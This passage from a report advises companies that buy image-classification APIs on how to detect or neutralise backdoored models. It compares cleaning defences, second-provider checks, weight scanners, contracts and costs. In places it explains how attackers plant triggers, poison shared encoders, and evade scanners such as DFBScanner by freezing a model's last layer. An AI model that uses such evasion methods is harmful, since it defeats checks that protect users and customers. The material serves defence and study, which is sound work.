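| Accuracy on triggered images, small patch | 4.7% | 17.3% | 71.9% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy on triggered images, blended picture | 0.1% | 30.7% | 38.1% | 74.7% |
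| Accuracy on triggered images, slight warping | 9.8% | 41.6% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 91.3% | 74.7% | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| Time for a single image | – | 7.49 s | 0.40 s | 0.12 s |

BDFirewall is clearly better than the other two against patches and blended pictures, and about as good as SampDetox against warping. The results also held for other networks. On a vision transformer, attack success fell to between 0.7% and 6.9% for the seven attacks tested. However, none of the attackers had designed a trigger to survive BDFirewall. Even so, when Li and colleagues used a stronger pattern of stripes, which changed colour values by up to 40 steps, accuracy on triggered images was only 59%.

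Li and colleagues claim that attacks succeed 33.25% less often on average with BDFirewall than with the best earlier defence. They also claim a speedup of up to 111 times, but this applies to large batches, and the times in the paper imply a factor of 99 over ZIP for a batch of 128 images. For a single photo, BDFirewall is about three times as fast as SampDetox.

A delay of 0.12 seconds would hardly matter to someone uploading a photo, but the times seem to be for images of 32 × 32 pixels. A photo of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels. Even on the test images, cleaning takes about 30 times as long as classification. A faster version with five diffusion steps took less than half the time, but accuracy on images with a blended picture fell from 75% to 62%.

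The loss of accuracy on clean photos is a bigger concern, because it affects every upload. Accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points for the patch model in the table, and by 2 points for a vision transformer with the same kind of backdoor. Suppose 100 of the website's million uploads carry a patch. If the transformer results applied to the filter, it would classify about 91 of those 100 photos correctly after cleaning, but it would also make about 20,000 more mistakes on the others.

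If the website needs to defend only against patches, it could use the first stage alone. In tests on CIFAR-10, this cut attack success to 0.9% and gave 90.7% of triggered images the right label, which is better than the full system. It had almost no effect on attacks that use blended pictures or warping.

The website could also send both the original and the cleaned photo, and have a person review the photo only when the original comes back as "allow" and the cleaned version as "block". This takes one extra query per photo, and most decisions would still be based on the original, which cleaning hasn't damaged. SWARM's switch wouldn't help the provider much here, because the backdoor has to be on for the original request, and the cleaned copy should come back as "block" whether the backdoor is on or off. To hide the attack, the provider would have to detect that the two photos belong together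 and falsify the second answer too.

### Lost details and ordinary objects

Li and colleagues tested BDFirewall on everyday objects, animals and similar subjects, which a model can usually recognise without fine detail. Other tasks, such as face recognition, depend on small features that a diffusion model might change.

These defences could damage medical images and documents in the same way, although no one seems to have published tests on either. A diffusion model fills gaps with whatever looks plausible, so it might smooth away a hairline fracture or turn a blurred 3 into an 8. BDFirewall's first stage removes small areas that don't match their surroundings, so it might also remove a scratch on a machine part, a stamp on a contract or a small bright spot on an X-ray. In one test with a black-and-white trigger on a dark background, it marked only the white parts because the black ones didn't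 stand out.

Before using any cleaning method, such a customer should run a few hundred of their own labelled images through the service with and without cleaning. Many of these images should depend on a small detail for the right answer, because average accuracy could hide a loss on such images. For a medical service, even a small loss of accuracy may be worse than the risk of a backdoor, which nobody has yet found in a commercial API.

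Triggers made of ordinary objects cause the opposite problem, because they look as if they belong in the photo. Li and colleagues tried a backdoor that made a model misclassify green cars, and BDFirewall failed to stop it because the colour is part of the car, which leaves no foreign pattern to remove. BDFirewall did stop two attacks that imitate physical conditions, including one that uses reflections, because their triggers still differed from the rest of the image.

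Li and colleagues consider the green-car attack narrow because the attacker can only use photos of green cars. That restriction is a real limit on attacks that must work on any upload. It is less of a limit when the target is a face recognition system and the trigger is something an attacker can put on, such as black-framed glasses. A cleaning method that removed glasses from every face would also alter photos of honest people who wear them.

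### Removing a backdoor without finding it

BDFirewall's results are experimental, so a new trigger may defeat it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for defences that provably work, even against backdoors that nobody can detect. They compare the idea to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

Their starting point is a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, and the user doesn't know which. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

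- C(x, y) = P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

Each P(…) stands for one call to the program. The two u's cancel, so the result is x + y if all three calls are correct. For example, to add 27 and 45 modulo 100 with u = 60, the program calculates 27 + 60 = 87 and 45 − 60 = 85. It then adds 87 and 85, which gives 72, the same as 27 + 45.

Suppose an attacker has made P give a false answer to 27 + 45. The user asks that exact question for only two of the 100 possible values of u, so the attacker's change rarely matters. The random errors matter more, because all three calls are correct only about 61% of the time. But the user can quickly reduce the risk of error, without learning which inputs P gets wrong, by repeating the calculation with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the risk is about 1% at most.

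Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to machine learning models. If the correct answers nearly follow a linear function without a constant term, then f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u), so a customer can send x + u and u, for a random u, and work out the answer for x without sending x. Their actual method chooses the random inputs so that each one, on its own, looks like ordinary data. A model that is accurate on ordinary data will answer most of them correctly, even if it has a backdoor at x.

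Such methods provably work for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. For another group of functions with yes-or-no answers, including short decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs, they can produce an entire clean model. All the methods need only black-box access, so in principle a customer could use them through an API.

The guarantee is that the answer will be essentially the same as one from a clean model of good accuracy, whether or not the original model had a backdoor. This is slightly weaker than it may sound, because the answer can still be wrong. If the clean model would have allowed a particular explicit photo by mistake, the repaired one may do so too.

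This approach differs from randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples. Smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with a little random noise added, and takes the most common answer. Goldwasser and colleagues object that this assumes the model classifies most nearby images correctly. Someone who controls the model can make it misclassify all the images near a given one without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. For example, when Li and colleagues used only BDFirewall's third stage, which adds noise and then removes it, the small-patch attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

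When the answers for inputs close to the original are corrupted, the customer needs to ask about very different inputs and combine the results. This is easy for addition, because (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. Nobody knows a comparable rule for photographs. If the website adds the colour values of an explicit photo to those of a random photo of a bicycle, the filter's answer for the mixture reveals little about the explicit photo, and there is no known way to subtract the bicycle's contribution.

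Goldwasser and colleagues show that a secure method has to assume something about the kind of data, and image recognition doesn't fit any of the function classes they cover. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models, but the proofs don't give customers of vision APIs a tool they can use today.

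## Second providers, self-hosting and contracts

Nobody knows how to combine a suspect filter's answers into one that the website can trust. But the website could buy a second opinion from another provider or run an open model on its own computers. It could also use its contract to get more information from its current provider.

### Asking a second service

Let f₁ be the website's filter and f₂ a filter from another provider. For an explicit photo x that carries the trigger, the website should see

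- f₁(T(x)) = "allow"
- f₂(T(x)) = "block"

The trigger has no special effect on f₂, because nobody planted it there. If a person reviews every photo that f₁ allows and f₂ blocks, the website catches triggered photos about as often as f₂ catches explicit photos in general. If f₂ blocks 95% of explicit photos, the website catches about 95% of triggered ones.

The website doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or how the backdoor works, so a signature backdoor is as easy to detect as one triggered by a chequered square. The provider can't avoid detection by switching the backdoor off for tests either, because it has to be on for the real request, and the second request goes to another company.

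Checking images with a second provider won't catch every attack, because an adversarial pattern built to fool one model often fools others too. The second provider also receives the users' photos, which the website's privacy policy may not allow.

Sending a random sample of uploads to the second provider costs much less than sending all of them, and it's often enough to discover an attack. If 100 of a million uploads carry a trigger, a 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a chance above 99.9%. But even with the 10% sample, about 90 of the triggered photos still go online, and the reviewers have to realise that the ones they caught aren't ordinary mistakes. A pattern shared by several of the caught photos would be a strong hint.

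### How often honest services disagree

Ordinary mistakes, rather than backdoors, cause most disagreements between the two filters. Suppose 1% of the website's million monthly uploads are explicit, and each filter correctly classifies 95% of explicit photos and 95% of harmless ones, with independent mistakes. Each month, the second filter would then block about 47,500 photos that the first allowed. Roughly 47,000 of these would be harmless photos that the second filter blocked by mistake, and 475 would be explicit photos that the first one missed.

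At $18 an hour and ten seconds per photo, a human reviewer costs five cents a photo, or about $2,375 a month for these reviews. If the second service returns scores, the website can count only its confident "block" answers. If the service blocked 1% of harmless photos and 80% of explicit ones at the chosen threshold, reviews would cost about $500 a month, but the website would catch only 80 of the 100 triggered photos.

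Real services can disagree far more. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers that commercial services gave between 2020 and 2022. Google, Microsoft and Face++ each sorted photos of faces into seven emotions. On four collections of photos, the least accurate service was wrong on 32% to 39%, while all three were wrong on 7% to 18%. So on at least 18% to 26% of the photos, the least accurate service was wrong and another was right. Emotions are a hard case because even people disagree about them, but three text services that only had to label reviews positive or negative also disagreed on at least 8% of them.

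These figures are old, and a customer can get better ones by sending 2,000 of their own photos to both services for less than $5.

The services' mistakes also overlap. If the three emotion services had made independent mistakes, all three would have been wrong together on only 2% to 4% of the photos. The actual rate was four to six times as high. When one service improved, only about 10% of its improvement came from items that both of the others had got wrong. A second service will therefore catch fewer of the first one's ordinary mistakes than the calculation above suggests.

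General models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models agree with each other more than with the correct answers, especially if they come from the same company. The paper covers text, but its finding is a good reason not to pair a large and a small model from one provider.

### When both services share an encoder

Checking a second provider's answers is little help in detecting a backdoor that both services inherited. Suppose both filters use an encoder poisoned with BadEncoder, the method from Jia and colleagues, so that triggered photos get nearly the same embedding as a harmless photo of a bicycle. Both filters then answer "allow", which leaves no disagreement to review unless one of them misjudges the bicycle.

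This could easily happen by accident, because many developers reuse published encoders. Backdoors in other parts of a model spread less easily. Liu and Zhang point out that attacks altering the language model often don't carry over even between the small and large versions of LLaVA.

Two services with different encoders may still share training data. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues found an apparently unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned images. A popular model from the open-source project OpenCLIP had learned it. That model isn't a commercial API, but any other encoder trained on the same images could have learned the backdoor too. The researchers also found that standard outlier detectors easily pick out poisoned images in CLIP's training data, because the embeddings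 of those images have unusually few close neighbours. Only someone with the training data can run that check.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested the broader idea that systems with shared parts fail the same people. They found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. They studied fairness, not backdoors, but the mechanism is similar.

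A customer should therefore choose the second service by where its encoder comes from, not by its brand. Two resellers may even forward photos to the same provider. The customer can ask both providers in writing which encoder they use, or try Fu's method of identifying a published encoder from a service's answers. A local model is a safer choice, because the customer knows which encoder it uses. The customer may still not know which encoder the first service uses, because its provider may decline to name it.

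### Comparing two models from the inside

Someone with the weights can compare two models more thoroughly. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who pays two independent providers to train a model for the same task and receives both models. Its method searches for a patch that pushes a model towards one answer while making the two models' internal activations as different as possible. A backdoor makes such a patch easier to find. In a deep layer of CLIP, activation similarity was 0.795 for clean models and 0.314 for backdoored ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

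The patch might exploit an ordinary weakness rather than a planted backdoor, so the method then retrains both models briefly on clean data, which usually weakens a backdoor. If the patch's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the method flags the model. In one set of tests, the method wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models without this second step and none with it.

On CLIP, the method caught 90% to 100% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean ones. Wang and colleagues claim perfect detection across six kinds of model, but their table lists 80% for one and 90% for two others. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know how the detector works. Retraining strengthens the dormant backdoors that Jin and colleagues built, so the retraining test might well miss them. The comparison would probably also fail if both models had the same backdoor.

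*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes CleanGen, a lighter method for text that compares the probabilities a suspect model and a trusted one give to each next piece of text. Where the suspect model is far more confident than the trusted one, CleanGen uses the trusted model's choice instead. This works only if the trusted model is clean.

An API customer can't use either method on the service itself, because the first needs the models' activations and the second needs control over how the suspect model writes its answer. A customer who gets the weights can use both.

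### Running an open model

The website could download FalconsAI's filter, or train its own task layers on a published encoder, and stop paying per query. A million photos a month is one every 2.6 seconds, which one modest server can handle. If the server costs $400 a month and an engineer spends ten hours a month on it at $60 an hour, the total is $1,000, the same as Amazon's fee for a million photos. Self-hosting saves little money at this volume, and the website would also have to retrain the filter when new kinds of photo appear.

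Self-hosting gives the website more control. The model changes only when the website changes it, so old test results stay valid. No provider can switch a backdoor on for one account, because the website runs the server and can read the code around the model. The website also avoids query fees on tests that would be expensive through an API. BackdoorIDS, the per-image detector from Huang and colleagues, would need only computing time on the website's own machine.

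The main new risk is a poisoned download. Many hubs list a hash for each file, and a matching hash shows that the file arrived unchanged. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a hash from the same untrusted source is no evidence that the model behaves well, since an attacker who replaced the file could also replace the hash. A match with a known-clean copy of the weights would be much stronger evidence, but the customer must already have one. A format such as safetensors is also a sensible choice, because it stores only numbers and so can't run hidden code when loaded.

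Fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor, so a customer who fine-tunes a downloaded model should scan it again afterwards. Jin and colleagues explain that an attacker targeting a hospital's pneumonia detector might need only a limited set of chest X-rays from a public source.

### How well white-box scanners work

The fastest recent scanner reads only the last layer of a classifier. That layer gives class i the score

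- z = w·v + b

where v is the list of numbers from the rest of the network, and w and b are the weights and the constant for class i. A trigger changes v, and the target class must then outscore all the others. Training often achieves this by making the target class's w or b unusually large, which leaves a trace in the file.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, turned this into a scanner called DFBScanner. It uses 62 measures of how unusual each class's weights are and compares them with those of clean models. It caught 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models, wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones, and took about a millisecond per model. They report that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

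An attacker who knows about DFBScanner can avoid it by training a clean model, freezing its last layer and then planting the backdoor in the rest. This reduced detection to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. It also lowered the attacks' success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and the model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

This weakness matters especially to anyone who downloads an encoder. If the website trains the last layer itself on clean photos, as in the BadEncoder attack, the trigger never appears in that layer's training data, so DFBScanner would probably find nothing wrong with the layer. DECREE is the better tool here because it examines the encoder. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), however, encoder scanners can be sensitive to the choice of layer and distance measure, and an attacker can imitate the statistics of clean embeddings.

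A backdoor can also be in the prompt, with the encoder unchanged. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for customers who pay a provider to adapt CLIP with a prompt and then receive the result. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 and 0.687 for two older methods they adapted to the task. A website could use the scanner if it runs a purchased prompt on its own server, but not if it only buys answers.

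The most demanding public tests come from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Teams submitted their scanners as finished programs, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of methods that search for a trigger. In five rounds with image classifiers, the best AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93, which is useful but clearly worse than the near-perfect scores in many papers.

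Scanners that only analyse weights were fast and did well on small models, but were much less effective on large ones. Many detectors were also sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. Clean models caused false alarms because they also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a detected backdoor an unsolved problem, so a customer who gets a credible alarm should replace the model rather than try to repair it.

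Published accuracy figures for backdoor defences generally deserve some suspicion. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Very few defences were tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that results on the easy datasets didn't carry over to realistic ones. About 80% of the papers come with code, so customers who host their own models can try a scanner on a model in which they have planted a backdoor.

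### What service terms allow

A customer who stays with an API has to test it within the provider's terms. Sending labelled photos and comparing the API's answers with the labels is ordinary use. AWS's service terms have allowed customers to benchmark its services, provided that anyone who publishes results also publishes the information others need to repeat the test.

Searching for triggers or identifying the encoder is riskier. The standard terms of AWS, Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic all restrict reverse engineering, and a provider could mistake 200,000 strange images for an attempt to copy its model. Several providers also forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, which could affect a website that wants to train a second filter on the first one's labels. A customer can avoid both problems by getting written permission before a large test.

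Standard terms cover changes to the model in less detail. AWS and Google Cloud have long promised 12 months' notice before they withdraw an important feature. That promise probably doesn't cover a retrained model that returns the same kinds of label, because no feature has been withdrawn. Providers of general models such as OpenAI and Anthropic do better, because they let customers request a particular version by name. Customers still have to trust that the name always refers to the same weights.

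### Who carries the legal duty

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against attacks on training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and on pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning. A backdoor inherited from a pre-trained encoder is a clear example of model poisoning.

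The duty falls on the "provider", which in the Act means the company that puts the high-risk system on the market or into use under its own name. A medical software firm that builds a diagnostic product on somebody else's vision API is therefore the provider of that product and carries the duty, even though it has never seen the weights. Article 25 requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. This requirement doesn't apply to free open-source components other than general-purpose models, so a firm that downloads a small free encoder has to do its own checking.

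An organisation that only uses a high-risk system has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Article 15 has two gaps for these customers. It refers to unauthorised third parties, so it doesn't clearly cover a provider that plants a backdoor in its own model, though doing so could break other laws. It also applies only to high-risk systems, such as many medical devices and some uses of biometric identification. A filter for second-hand goods is unlikely to count as high-risk. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a firm needs to check which date applies to its product.

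The US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It distinguishes backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model itself. NIST notes that model poisoning can happen through a supplier. The taxonomy is voluntary, but it gives both sides of a contract a shared definition of what the supplier should guard against.

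### Clauses worth asking for

A website that spends $1,000 a month will usually have to accept standard terms from a large provider. Bigger customers, and those who buy from smaller vendors, can ask for more:

- Fixed versions: the provider names the exact model, prompt and surrounding software, and gives notice before it changes any of them. The customer can then repeat its tests before the switch.
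- Origin of the base model: the provider says which encoder it uses, where it got the file, and which scans it ran before and after adapting it. This also tells the customer whether a second service would be independent.
- Third-party inspection: someone outside the company may examine the weights and code, and publishes hashes of what they saw. Combined with attestation, this links the inspection to the answers that the customer receives.
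- Logs: the provider records the model version, time and answer for every request, and keeps the records long enough for an investigation.
- Permission to test: the customer may send altered images and repeated queries without breaking the terms.

The usefulness of the third clause depends partly on who the inspector is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* distinguishes external auditors, whom the audited company hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. An external auditor may depend on the provider for future work, so a customer would do better to choose and pay the inspector.

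An authority could also test a provider without warning. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), the authority compares the provider's models with its own pool of clean and poisoned models, up to 90 of each in the experiments. A regulator could afford to train that many models, but a single customer probably couldn't.

The customer can keep a log without anyone's permission. For each photo, the website could store a hash, the answer, the time and any version number. If a trigger later becomes known, the staff can search the stored photos for it and find out which ones got through.

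### A monthly budget

For N images a month, the cost is roughly

- cost = N·p·(1 + k) + N·r·h

Here p is the price per query, k the number of extra queries per image, r the share of images that a person reviews, and h the cost of one review. A second provider at the same price counts as one extra query per image.

At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, a million images cost about $1,500, and a second provider at that price brings the total to $3,000. Using Google alone but sending five extra queries per image would cost about $8,500 in total, including its lower rate beyond five million queries. Reviewing 2% of the images at five cents each adds $1,000.

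The next table applies the formula to a website that pays Amazon $1.00 per 1,000 for its main filter and Google $1.50 per 1,000 for second opinions. The figures exclude volume discounts.

| Measure | Photos reviewed | Monthly total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main filter alone | None | $1,000 |
| Replaying 500 saved photos a week | None | $1,002 |
| Second opinion on a random 10% | 4,750 | $1,388 |
| Second opinion on every photo, confident "block" answers only | About 10,000 | $3,000 |
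| Second opinion on every photo | 47,500 | $4,875 |
| Second opinion on every photo, with disagreement as high as for emotions | 180,000 | $11,500 |
| Five altered copies of every photo | None | $6,000 |
| A person checks every photo, with no filter | 1,000,000 | $50,000 |

Testing five altered copies of each photo costs more than getting a second provider's opinion on every photo, even with 47,500 reviews included, and a provider that recognises the copies can defeat the test. For most customers, the second opinion is the better purchase, as long as the two services don't share an encoder. It also catches ordinary mistakes, so it is useful even if there is no backdoor.

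A shop that uses labels to sort product photos has little reason to pay for more than the weekly replay. Few people would gain from a wrong label, and the shop can correct it later. The second-hand website faces more risk, because sellers have a motive to get forbidden photos through. It could start with the 10% sample and move to checking every photo if the reviewers find something suspicious.

High-stakes uses often involve far fewer images, which makes strong measures affordable. An office that opens its doors by face recognition 10,000 times a month would pay $25 for two services at the prices above. If the services disagree 5% of the time and a guard paid the same $18 an hour needs 30 seconds to check an identity card, the reviews add $75. The office could open the door only when both services agree, and run one of the two models on its own server to know which encoder that model uses.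 In medicine, the reviewer is a specialist whose time costs much more, so the share of disagreements matters more than the query fees. A hospital should measure that share on its own images before it signs a contract, and should insist on fixed versions and an independent inspection.
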